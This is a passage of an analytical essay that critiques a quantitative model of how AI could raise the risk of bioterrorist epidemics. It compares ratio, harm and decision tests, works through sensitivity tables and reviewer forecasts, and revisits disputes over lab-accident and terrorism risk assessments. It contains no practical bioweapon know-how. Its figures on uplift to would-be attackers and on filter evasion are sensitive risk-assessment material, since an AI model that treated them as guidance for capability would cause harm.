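The survey's respondents, especially the experts, thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the natural record implies. Righetti suggests that such a virus may be much harder to design on purpose. This is some reason to prefer the lower averages, but the respondents had seen the historical data, so he treats their answers as a check on his estimate and not as independent evidence. Some of his reviewers expected a biologist to cause far more deaths than a STEM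 graduate, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as many. The model uses the same D for everyone, so if they are right, it understates how much of the expected harm comes from people with doctorates.

Forecasts offer another way to estimate the tail. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasters' estimates of the chance that a biological catastrophe kills 1%, 10% or 100% of humanity by 2100. The ratios between these estimates imply how severe such events would be. For instance, if forecasters gave a 4% chance that an event kills at least 1% of people and a 1% chance that one kills at least 10%, this would imply that a quarter of the events that kill at least 1% also kill at least 10%.

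This method can cover unprecedented events, but it depends on people distinguishing reliably between very small probabilities. It also excludes most of the epidemics in Righetti's model, which fall below the threshold of 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people.

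## When AI counts as the decisive factor

Whether AI would be the decisive factor in bioterrorism depends partly on what "decisive" means. It could mean that most of the risk would disappear without AI, that AI adds a large number of expected deaths, or that AI changes what a government or company should do. Under the same estimates, AI can meet one of these definitions and fail another.

The ratio test divides the risk with AI by the risk without it. The share of the risk that depends on AI is then:

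share due to AI = 1 − (1 ÷ ratio)

If the risk with AI is twice the risk without it, AI accounts for half of the resulting risk, and at any higher ratio it accounts for most of it. AI meets the harm test if the risk with it exceeds the risk without it by more than a stated number of deaths a year. It meets the action test if the best choice with AI differs from the best choice without it.

Suppose AI raises expected deaths from 10 a year to 100. The ratio is 10, but AI adds only 90 deaths a year. If AI instead raises expected deaths from 10,000 a year to 15,000, the ratio is 1.5, but AI adds 5,000 deaths a year. If AI counts as decisive when it adds at least 1,000 deaths a year, it is decisive only in the second case. A ratio test with a threshold between 1.5 and 10 would give the opposite result.

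The action test can give a different answer from both of the other tests. If a vaccine stockpile is worth buying when we expect 10,000 deaths a year, it is still worth buying when AI raises that to 15,000, so the extra 5,000 deaths don't change the decision. A company might find that withholding its model saves almost nobody, because anyone can download an equally capable one. On the other hand, if AI adds 90 deaths a year, that could justify a cheap filter on dangerous questions where nobody would have paid for one before.

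### What the main scenario assumes

In Righetti's main scenario, AI systems raise by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can produce a known virus in a three-month trial. They also help STEM graduates write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on average, or "satisfactory". In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5. The scenario describes the risk before anyone adds new safeguards.

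The ten points apply only to STEM graduates, and the other changes are assumptions. He doubles the laboratory success rate for people with doctorates, because AI that helps graduates this much might also help experts, though less. He raises the rate tenfold for everyone else. He also doubles the attempt rate for both groups without doctorates, because more people might try if they knew AI had improved their chances. All other inputs stay the same.

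| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success rate, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success rate with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Attempts per million people per year, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people per year with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Risk from this group rises by a factor of | 2 | 22 | 20 |
| Share of baseline risk | 69.6% | 22.8% | 7.6% |
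| Share of risk with AI | 17.5% | 63.3% | 19.2% |

The last three rows are hand calculations from his rounded inputs.

In his simulations, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% a year to 1.05%, with a 90% credible interval from 0.15% to 12.75%. Median deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with an interval from 1,200 to 305,000. The risk rises sevenfold, less than the elevenfold rise in the number of capable people, because most of the baseline risk comes from people with doctorates, whose success rate only doubles.

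A ratio of 7 means that 86% of the risk in the scenario depends on AI. This is not the share of attackers who would use AI, since all of them might use it, including people with doctorates who would have succeeded without it.

In the trial that Righetti describes, the control group can use the internet and AI systems roughly as good as the best of 2023. The ten points are therefore what newer systems add to older ones. To estimate the full effect of AI, an analyst would also have to estimate what the 2023 systems contribute. The Boston trial comes closer to measuring that contribution because its comparison group had only the internet.

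The sevenfold rise also depends on AI reaching both capabilities. If that had a one-in-six chance of happening, the average risk would be 0.30% a year (one-sixth of 1.05% plus five-sixths of 0.15%), twice the baseline. On Righetti's numbers, the prospect of these capabilities therefore passes the ratio test if they are more than about 17% likely.

For the harm test, he reports 12,000 additional deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion using the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's figure of $8.75 million per death. But 12,000 is the difference between two medians, and a threshold in expected deaths should be compared with the difference between two means. Multiplying his rounded inputs gives about 4,300 expected deaths a year in the baseline and 34,000 with AI, so AI adds about 30,000, or two and a half times his figure. Using his lower operational success rate of 26% for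 people without doctorates, AI adds about 24,000. His model's true means are probably higher still, because the long upper tail of the attempt rate pulls its mean well above the central value.

### Which changes drive the result

The overall ratio is an average of the three groups' increases, weighted by each group's share of the baseline risk:

(0.696 × 2) + (0.228 × 22) + (0.076 × 20) = 7.9

The next table adds Righetti's changes one at a time. It uses two of his three values for the operational success rate, O, of people without doctorates.

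| Changes included | Ratio if O is 33% | Ratio if O is 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success of STEM graduates | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Laboratory success of all three groups | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Laboratory success of all three groups, and attempts by people without doctorates | 7.9 | 7.0 |

The last row of the 26% column matches the sevenfold rise in his simulations. Only the top row follows directly from the trial he describes. That row passes the ratio test by itself, but it accounts for less than half of the full ratio.

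In the 33% column, when the doubled attempt rates are added last, they raise the ratio from 4.7 to 7.9, which is almost half of the total increase. If the attempt rates double while laboratory success stays at its baseline, the ratio is only 1.3. Doubling the number of attempts matters much more when many of the people attempting can succeed. About 43% of the total increase occurs only when laboratory success and attempt rates both rise, so we can't assign it to either change alone.

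For the same reason, the shares we attribute to different causes can add up to more than 100%. The risk in the scenario would be 84% lower without the improvements in laboratory success and 41% lower without the extra attempts. Both could count as important causes, and a company that measures only laboratory uplift would miss the part of the increase that comes from more people trying.

At least one reviewer of the model left the attempt rates unchanged because raising them seemed "too speculative", and two others made similar comments. With unchanged attempt rates and Righetti's other changes, the estimated risk with AI is 4.7 times the risk without it, so AI still accounts for 79% of the risk.

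The result in the top row is uncertain because it assumes that a ten-point gain in a trial becomes a ten-point gain among real attackers. On the persistence curve described earlier, the gain is only 3.2 points and the ratio is 1.7. If half of attackers last three months, the gain is five points and the ratio is 2.1. The ratio reaches 2 at a gain of about 4.4 points. A model could therefore meet the trial threshold and still fail the ratio test, unless it also helped other groups or led more people to try.

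### Changing one input at a time

The earlier example of a ten-point rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success rate helps show what makes AI decisive. With the central inputs, this rise adds 660,000 capable people, increases the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.4 percentage points, and adds about 9,900 expected deaths a year.

The table repeats this calculation with different inputs. Each changed value is one end of Righetti's 90% credible interval for that input, except in the row that lowers all three attempt rates.

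| Input changed | Ratio | Added chance of an epidemic per year | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 0.4 points | 9,900 |
| STEM attempt rate of 0.003 per million | 1.3 | 0.04 points | 990 |
| STEM attempt rate of 0.3 per million | 8.5 | 4 points | 99,000 |
| STEM baseline laboratory success of 0.1% | 3.9 | 0.4 points | 9,900 |
| STEM baseline laboratory success of 4% | 2.4 | 0.4 points | 9,900 |
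| PhD attempt rate of 0.03 per million | 7.1 | 0.4 points | 9,900 |
| PhD attempt rate of 3 per million | 1.3 | 0.4 points | 9,900 |
| All three attempt rates ten times lower | 3.3 | 0.04 points | 990 |
| 100,000 deaths per epidemic | 3.3 | 0.4 points | 400 |

How often people with doctorates make attempts is unrelated to how much AI helps STEM graduates, yet it changes the ratio from 7.1 to 1.3. The same added 0.4 points are most of the total if experts almost never try, but a small part of it if experts are already very dangerous. A ratio on its own can therefore mislead readers about how much harm AI would do.

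The baseline laboratory success rate of STEM graduates also affects the ratio but not the harm. The scenario specifies a gain in percentage points, so ten more people in every hundred succeed whether the baseline is 0.1% or 4%. If AI instead multiplied any baseline by eleven, a rate of 0.1% would rise to only 1.1%, and the added risk would be a tenth as large.

The death toll per epidemic and the chance that a release causes one both affect the harm. They cancel out of the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it, as long as they are the same for every group and AI doesn't change them. Experts who disagree about how deadly an epidemic would be can therefore still agree that AI multiplies the risk by 3.3.

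The STEM attempt rate affects both tests. At 0.003 per million, AI accounts for less than a quarter of the risk, while at 0.3 per million it accounts for 88%. The lower rate is plausible because Righetti's method gives roughly that value after correcting the two errors described earlier. If the correction applies only to STEM graduates, AI fails the ratio test. If it applies to all three groups, the ratio stays at 3.3 and the added deaths fall to 990.

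AI passes the ratio test here if STEM graduates account for more than 10% of the baseline risk, because multiplying a tenth of the risk by 11 doubles the total. Their share is 23% under Righetti's central values. It would fall to 10% if the attempt rate were about 0.011 per million, roughly a third of his estimate.

How often a simulation would give a ratio below 2 depends on whether the attempt rates for different groups move together. If the rates for people with doctorates and STEM graduates vary independently across his ranges, with everything else at its central value, a rough calculation puts the ratio below 2 in about 30% of draws. If all three rates rise and fall by the same factor, the ratio is 3.3 in every draw. Independent rates suit an analyst who thinks expertise and intent are unrelated, while rates that move together suit one who thinks a general wish to cause mass death drives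 attempts in every group.

The table also assumes that an epidemic is equally deadly whoever starts it, which some of the reviewers doubted. If people with doctorates instead caused 100 times as many deaths per epidemic as everyone else, raising the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates by ten percentage points would still multiply the chance of an epidemic by 3.3, but it would raise expected deaths by only about 3%. Under the same assumption, expected deaths in Righetti's full scenario would roughly double, almost entirely because he assumes that AI doubles the success rate of people with doctorates. A company that tests its models only on novices could then miss most of the harm.

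### Why overlapping ranges can mislead

The estimated chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% a year in the baseline and 0.15% to 12.75% in the AI scenario. These intervals overlap considerably, but the overlap does not imply that AI may make no difference.

The AI scenario and the baseline share most of their inputs. If people try to cause epidemics more often than Righetti thinks, both risks are higher than he thinks. Uncertainty about shared inputs can therefore make the two estimates overlap even when we know which risk is higher. Similarly, if we know the height of a hill only to within 50 metres, our estimates for the ground floor and the tenth floor of a building on top of it will overlap. We still know which floor is higher, because an error about the hill moves both estimates by the same amount.

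The table shows three draws from a simplified simulation in which only a common factor in the attempt rates is uncertain.

| Attempt rates relative to best guess | Baseline risk per year | Risk per year with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.015% | 0.105% | 7 |
| Equal | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
| Ten times | 1.5% | 10.5% | 7 |

The ranges overlap from 0.105% to 1.5%, but the ratio is always 7. To compare two scenarios, an analyst should use each draw to calculate both and record their ratio and difference. The medians and intervals of these ratios and differences directly describe the effect of AI.

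If we fit lognormal distributions to Righetti's two intervals and draw from them independently, the baseline risk is higher than the AI risk about 15% of the time. In those cases, we are comparing a world with many attackers and no new AI to a world with few attackers and capable AI. If we calculate both risks from the same draw of inputs, the baseline risk can't be higher, because his scenario raises some inputs and lowers none.

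In his conclusion, he estimates the increase separately, at about one percentage point, with an interval from 0.1 to 10. That interval lies entirely above zero only because the scenario assumes that AI helps. An analyst unsure whether real systems reach the required level would need to include draws in which AI adds nothing.

Sharing draws also doesn't make the size of the effect certain. The ratio of 7 is constant in the table because a single factor affects every group equally. If each group had its own uncertain factor, the ratio would vary from draw to draw, as it did when the two attempt rates varied independently.

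### What the reviewers expected

The eleven reviewers estimated the same scenario. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year to 0.6%, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.3%. Their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000, with an interval from 550 to 250,000. The ratio is 6 for epidemics and 4 for deaths, somewhat below Righetti's 7 for both.

The six subject-matter experts among them gave less consistent answers. The table compares their medians with his. Its last column shows a further scenario, in which technology also helps with virus discovery.

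| | Baseline | Main AI scenario | With virus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, Righetti | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Capable people, experts | 75,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| Deaths per year, experts | 5,000 | 7,000 | 68,000 |

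In the main scenario, the experts' median risk triples, but their median deaths rise by only 40%. AI therefore passes the ratio test for epidemics but fails it for deaths, even though the same six people gave both estimates. Dividing the median deaths by the median risk gives the odd result that AI makes epidemics about half as deadly, with an average epidemic killing 2.5 million people in the baseline and 1.2 million with AI.

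No expert has to believe that. Each median may come from a different person, so the product of the medians doesn't have to equal the median of the products. Three imaginary reviewers show how this can happen.

| Reviewer | Deaths per epidemic | Risk per year, baseline → AI | Deaths per year, baseline → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 million | 0.05% → 0.07% | 5,000 → 7,000 |
| Ben | 500,000 | 0.2% → 0.6% | 1,000 → 3,000 |
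| Cara | 2 million | 1% → 3% | 20,000 → 60,000 |
| Median | 2 million | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

Each reviewer multiplies correctly and keeps the death toll per epidemic fixed. Ben's estimate of the risk is the median, and he expects AI to triple the risk. Ana's estimate of the number of deaths is the median, and she expects AI to make little difference. Two of the three reviewers think AI triples expected deaths, which the medians don't show. The mean number of deaths rises from about 8,700 to 23,300, a factor of 2.7.

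A better summary would be the median of the reviewers' individual ratios. Those ratios are 1.4, 3 and 3, so the median is 3 for both epidemics and deaths.

The real experts may also have thought that AI mostly adds attacks by novices and that novices cause smaller epidemics, in which case they would expect deaths to rise less than the number of epidemics. They could also depart from the model in their final estimates. We can't tell from the group medians alone how much of the gap comes from these reasons and how much from the properties of medians.

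The reviewers disagreed about AI's effect. One thought that it might be stronger than others expected. Another thought that attempts would rise in every group, probably most among STEM graduates. A third didn't expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, and a fourth thought that the cost of materials would limit any increase. This last objection concerns the number of actors, which Righetti keeps the same in both scenarios.

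For the virus-discovery scenario, Righetti raises the escalation probability from 20% to 30% and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. These changes should multiply expected deaths by six, but his median rises by a factor of 3.7, from 14,000 to 52,000. His simulated medians seem to follow the middle of each range rather than his stated central value. If the new range for deaths, from 100,000 to 100 million, is lognormal, its median is 3.2 million, about three times the old median, and its mean is about 29 million, more than ten times the old mean. For the harm test, his figure of 50,000 added deaths a year could therefore be far too low.

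The experts' median estimate of deaths rises almost tenfold between the two AI scenarios, but their median estimate of risk rises by only a third. Most of the harm they attribute to new technology depends on the third capability. Righetti allows this capability to come from AI or other tools, so we shouldn't attribute all the added deaths to AI.

### Forecasts with AI and with safeguards

The larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly instead of multiplying inputs. The median expert's baseline of 0.3% a year rose to 1.5% if AI systems gained several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That is a fivefold increase, so AI would account for 80% of the higher risk.

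The superforecasters responded much less to the troubleshooting test. Their median rose from 0.38% to 0.7%, a ratio of 1.8, which just fails the ratio test. Their median rose to 3%, and the experts' to 2.3%, in a scenario where trials showed that AI helped non-experts with laboratory work, planning and obtaining materials. Both ratios are close to 8. The two groups disagreed mainly about how much can be inferred from a written test, and far less about the danger if people really could do the work.

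Righetti considers a rise from 0.3% to about 2% the closest match to his own scenario, which is again a factor of about seven. The agreement is encouraging, but the survey's figures also include laboratory accidents. If accidents made up half of the 0.3% and AI didn't affect them, a rise to 1.5% overall would mean the risk of deliberate epidemics rose ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%.

The condition for the 1.5% figure may already be met. In 2025, one AI system outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting test questions in their own specialties. But the Boston trial found little or no gain for novices using models from the same year, which suggests that the test is a weaker sign of practical help than the experts assumed. The later forecast, that a fivefold gain in laboratory success would double the likelihood of an outbreak, is exactly at the threshold of the ratio test.

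The experts' median forecast fell from 1.5% to about 0.4% when they assumed protections on the AI models and mandatory checks on orders of genetic material. Taken at face value, these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk, though the medians may again come from different people.

This reduction matters more than the ratio for the action test. The checks on orders would apply to everyone, including people who never use AI, so AI could be the reason for adopting a measure that doesn't involve AI models.

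Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. At $8.75 million per death and with Righetti's central inputs, a safeguard that halves the deaths added by the ten-point rise in STEM laboratory success would be worth up to about $43 billion a year. Across his range for the STEM attempt rate, that value runs from $4.3 billion to $430 billion. If the safeguard costs $1 billion a year, it is worth having anywhere in that range, even where AI fails the ratio test, so a better estimate of the attempt rate wouldn't change the decision. If it costs $20 billion a year, perhaps because it slows useful research, it is worth having at the central attempt rate but not at the bottom of the range.

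## Objections to the method and the decisions it can support

Righetti acknowledges that risk analysts have long argued about whether to quantify terrorism risk. Some say the inputs are guesses. Others say fixed probabilities will mislead because attackers change their plans when they see the defences. A model of lone attackers also leaves out the states and organisations with the most resources.

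### A dispute over laboratory accidents

In a dispute in 2014 and 2015, two careful estimates of how likely some virus experiments were to cause a pandemic by accident differed by a factor of about 40 million. The experiments might make certain viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and the US government had paused new funding for them. The estimates differed this much even though US authorities collect reports of infections among laboratory staff, which gave scientists better data than anyone has on bioterrorists.

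Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus, the chance that the infection spreads around the world, and the number of people it would kill. The national reports listed 4 infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Estimates of the chance of global spread ran from 5% to 60%. One laboratory doing this work for a year would therefore have a 0.01–0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, and Lipsitch and Inglesby put the expected deaths between 2,000 and 1.4 million. (They give the smallest possible death toll of a pandemic as 2 million, which looks like a slip. Their inputs give about 17 million, and only a number of that size leads to the 2,000.)

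The estimated infection rate depends heavily on which records are used. One US research institute counted 3 infections in 634,500 hours of high-security work, or about 1% a year for each full-time worker. The national reports imply a rate of 0.006% a year for each person, roughly 170 times lower, partly because they count everyone allowed to enter a laboratory, however little time those people spent there.

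In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), the virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same national reports and adjusted them for his own laboratory in Rotterdam, which did this kind of research. The table lists each adjustment separately. The first two factors and the total are hand calculations from his figures.

| Adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
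| None of the 4 infections involved a virus, so he assumes fewer than 1 | 4 | National reports |
| His laboratory has 10 staff, while the average one had 34 | 3.4 | National reports |
| Better equipment, more training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination prevents some infections | 2.9 | Vaccine studies |
| Prompt antiviral drugs prevent others | 5 | Drug studies |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
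| Quarantine cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to 1 or none | 100 | Laboratory policy |
| The virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 | Animal experiments |
| All of them together | 40 million | |

Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would have an infection that spread beyond the infected worker far less than once in 33 billion years. Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

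Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. They thought that vaccines and drugs would cut the spread from an infected worker by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. They also found double counting, because many of the workers behind the 0.2% figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment. There were no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, but an event that nobody has seen in n years could still have a yearly rate as high as 3/n. That limit is 0.15% here, not much below the original 0.2%.

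Several of the protections also depend on somebody noticing the infection. Drugs and quarantine do nothing for a worker who doesn't know they are infected, or for people at another laboratory who receive live virus by mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three recent incidents at US government laboratories in which staff sent out dangerous material they believed was safe. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed and Fouchier's two factors of 100 apply only to the other nine, together they divide the risk by about 10 instead of 10,000. Treating an attacker's obstacles as independent leads to the same kind of error.

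Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that the experiments would then be a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people, and that identifying those viruses was the reason for doing them. Fouchier's assumption could therefore lower the benefit of the experiments as well as their risk.

### What the numbers revealed

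Lynn Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, showed that even Fouchier's low infection rate could lead to a worrying result. Fouchier's figures imply one infection per million laboratory-years. Klotz considered 30 laboratories working for ten years and used the formula:

chance of at least one infection = 1 − (1 − P)ʸⁿ

P is the yearly chance for one laboratory, y is the number of years and n is the number of laboratories. With P at one in a million, the result is 0.03%. Klotz then assumed a 10% chance that the infection would start a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did. The product is 4,200 expected deaths over the decade, or 14 a year for each laboratory.

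In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) objected that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories had done such work, that Klotz gave no reason for the 10%, and that 140 million deaths was far more than any recorded flu pandemic had caused. He conceded that his own factor of 10 for better safety was an assumption that needed more analysis.

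Klotz's result depends much more on the chance of onward spread than on the number of laboratories, which is easy to argue about because anyone can count them. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* puts the number of laboratories at 14 as of 2017. Replacing Klotz's 30 with 14 lowers his result from 4,200 deaths to about 2,000. Keeping 30 laboratories but replacing his 10% chance of onward spread with 3 in 100,000, the top of Fouchier's range, lowers it to about one death.

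The US National Institutes of Health later paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for a fuller assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's work suggested a 0.002–0.1% chance per year that an accident in this type of US research would cause a pandemic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) used mostly Gryphon's numbers for one type of virus and estimated the chance at about 2 in 100,000 for ten laboratories over ten years. Per laboratory-year, that is at least 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and thousands of times higher than Fouchier's. Ritterson and Casagrande, both on Gryphon's staff, called for basic research on biosafety to reduce the risk of accidents in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017).

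Righetti himself cites Fouchier and Klotz as experts who reach vastly different conclusions from similar models. He still defends putting numbers on the inputs, because doing so shows how uncertain an estimate is and which premises the experts disagree about. The accident dispute supports his second point. Fouchier wrote down each factor, so his critics could answer them one by one. If he had only called the risk negligible and they had only called it serious, nobody could have seen that the answer depended mainly on what happens after a worker is infected.

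Righetti's model handles the first point better than either side of that dispute did. Fouchier multiplied mostly single values and called them conservative, though his critics thought they leaned the other way. Righetti and his reviewers give a range for each input. But ranges don't correct a mistake that everyone shares, and the two apparent errors in his attempt rate remained in the report after peer review, though readers can find them because he showed his working.

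He also accepts advice from the literature to keep such models simple and combine them with a written account of the threat. An analyst who follows that advice gives up some detail, but outsiders can check the result.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Terrorists can read a risk assessment, watch what a government protects and choose something else, whereas laboratory accidents don't depend on what anyone has written about them.

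This became the main criticism of the *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. DHS ranked 28 disease agents by risk. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the attackers' choices, such as their target. A computer model then combined these probabilities with simulated consequences.

DHS asked for an outside review, and the reviewers rejected its approach. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) lists mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. The committee also objected to how DHS represented terrorists, arguing that the probability that an attacker chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In its view, analysts should start with what attackers want and know,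 then work out what they would do.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, by five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), illustrates the problem with the attacks of September 11. Before 2001, experts would have given small probabilities both to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and to its choosing aeroplanes as weapons. Multiplying the two would have made the threat look insignificant. The example is weaker than it seems, because a low probability for one combination of target and weapon is compatible with a high probability of some attack. There are many combinations, and a complete model adds up their probabilities. Experts can still miss the combination an attacker chooses, or assign probability to options that a well-informed attacker would never consider.

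DHS (2008) disputed much of the review after reading a draft. It replied that specialists disagree about whether analysts may assign probabilities to terrorists' decisions, and that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. It accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said that error did not affect the results. DHS also criticised the committee's alternative models for assuming that attackers know which option would do the most harm. It said that even the US government, after years of work on simulations, could not always predict this. DHS said that attackers' beliefs about the consequences would be a better input, but it had no data on them.

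That last objection has some merit. A model of a perfectly informed attacker describes the worst case, which is useful for testing a defence but may greatly exaggerate the likely harm. DHS later promised to adopt the recommendations it considered credible, substantiated and actionable.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) develops the committee's argument with worked examples. Gerald Brown had served on the committee, so the article is not independent support for the committee's conclusions, but readers can check the arithmetic.

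In one example, an attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which reduces deaths from that plan to 100,000, or spread the same money over both, which reduces deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so the defender should apparently protect against B alone.

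Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which still succeeds 30% of the time. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated by hand from Brown and Cox's numbers.

| | Attacker can't check plan B | Attacker can check plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
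| Protect partly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's best choice depends on what the attacker can learn, and the defender can't infer that from the 30% and 60% figures. Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, which means listing the plausible possibilities and choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Here, that option is partial protection against both plans, with 144,000 expected deaths instead of 180,000.

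If the attacker can't check, however, the robust rule's partial protection leads to 60,000 more deaths than concentrating on B. A defender who could estimate the probability that the attacker can check would do better to concentrate on B whenever it was below about 63%. The robust rule makes most sense for a defender who has no idea what that probability is.

Another of their examples is a reply to the claim that expert judgement already allows for what attackers know. In some invented records, type A attacks succeed 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so a defender would strengthen defences against A. But the attackers know that skilled teams nearly always used A. Skilled teams succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while unskilled teams succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Either kind of team would roughly double its success rate by switching to B, and stronger defences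 against A would encourage the switch. In a rejoinder to their critics, Brown and Cox argue that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know can be worse than useless when the terrorists know something the analysts don't.

### How far adaptation affects Righetti's model

Righetti uses his model to estimate the total risk from a large population, not to rank targets or divide a defence budget. His attempt rate averages over people with many different reasons for acting, so the model doesn't have to predict which plan any of them would choose.

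Adaptation matters more when an analyst uses the model to judge a safeguard. Suppose a filter blocks half of the people who would otherwise succeed with an AI system's help. If half of those blocked then find another system without a filter, the safeguard stops only a quarter of the original group. An analyst who halves the laboratory success rate and changes nothing else will overstate the filter's effect by a factor of two. The safeguard's effect should therefore have its own range, including cases where most attackers get around it.

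The two sides also disagree about how well anyone can forecast such behaviour, and both cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Brown and Cox use his 2005 book to argue that experts' probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Righetti cites 2017 work by Tetlock and colleagues to argue that forecasting has shown promise where no good historical comparison exists. Neither work tested forecasts of lone attackers causing epidemics, and such events are too rare for forecasters to build a track record.

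### States and organised groups

Righetti's model leaves out states and larger organisations, which AI might also help. Some experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists were more concerned about specialised biological tools, which may let sophisticated actors do more. Such tools would mainly benefit people who already have laboratories, staff and money. A trial with novices would not measure that benefit, since the question would be whether the tools let experts do something they could not do before.

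There is also reason to expect few attacks by states. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, considers states unlikely to carry out large-scale attacks in the near term because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It still describes states as a traditional source of considerable biological risk, especially the Soviet Union, which had a very large weapons programme. CNAS thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to accidents by well-meaning scientists, which Righetti's model also excludes.

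Non-state organisations are harder to dismiss. If one such organisation tried to cause an epidemic every 30 years, with a 30% chance of a successful release, the risk would be 1% a year, slightly more than the 0.9% from all three of Righetti's groups combined. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one determined organisation per generation could matter as much as millions of lone graduates.

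Righetti replies that his estimate is a lower bound. That is true of total harm, which adding organisations can only increase, but not of the ratio between risk with AI and risk without it. Suppose AI raises the organisation's chance of success from 30% to 45%, while releases by lone attackers rise sevenfold, as in his main scenario. The annual chance of a release from either source then rises from about 1.9% to 7.6%. AI adds slightly more risk than in a model of lone attackers alone, but the ratio is about 4 instead of 7. Leaving out organised groups can therefore understate the risk AI adds while overstating how many times AI multiplies the risk.

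The omission also affects which safeguards look worthwhile. A filter that hinders a novice may barely slow an organisation with trained staff, while vaccines and early detection of outbreaks would help no matter who carried out the attack.

### Company thresholds for severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when its models need extra safeguards, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to "hundreds of billions of dollars". Righetti uses $100 billion as the threshold and concludes that his main AI scenario meets it. At his value of $8.75 million per death, $100 billion corresponds to about 11,400 deaths. The next table applies the same value to several estimates of how many deaths AI would add each year.

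| Estimate | Added deaths per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, difference between medians | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| Righetti's central inputs multiplied by hand | about 30,000 | $260 billion |
| All eleven reviewers, difference between medians | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| The six experts among them, difference between medians | 2,000 | $18 billion |

Righetti's figure is barely above the threshold. The reviewers' figures are below it, though differences between medians probably understate expected deaths in their case too. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, only the second row qualifies. A company relying on this comparison could find the threshold met or not met, depending on which kind of average it used.

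The comparison also mixes Righetti's yearly average with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which describes how bad an event would be. Every epidemic in his model, with or without AI, is large enough to meet the part of the definition about deaths. The definition doesn't specify how likely severe harm has to be before a company must act.

Once someone chooses that level, even a wide estimate can be informative. Righetti thinks that AI in his main scenario would add about one percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 10 points. He puts 95% of his probability above 0.1 points, so a company that refused to add more than that would need to act, while one that accepted up to 10 points would not. His estimate gives almost no guidance to a company with a limit of one point, which would need better evidence or a rule for cases of doubt.

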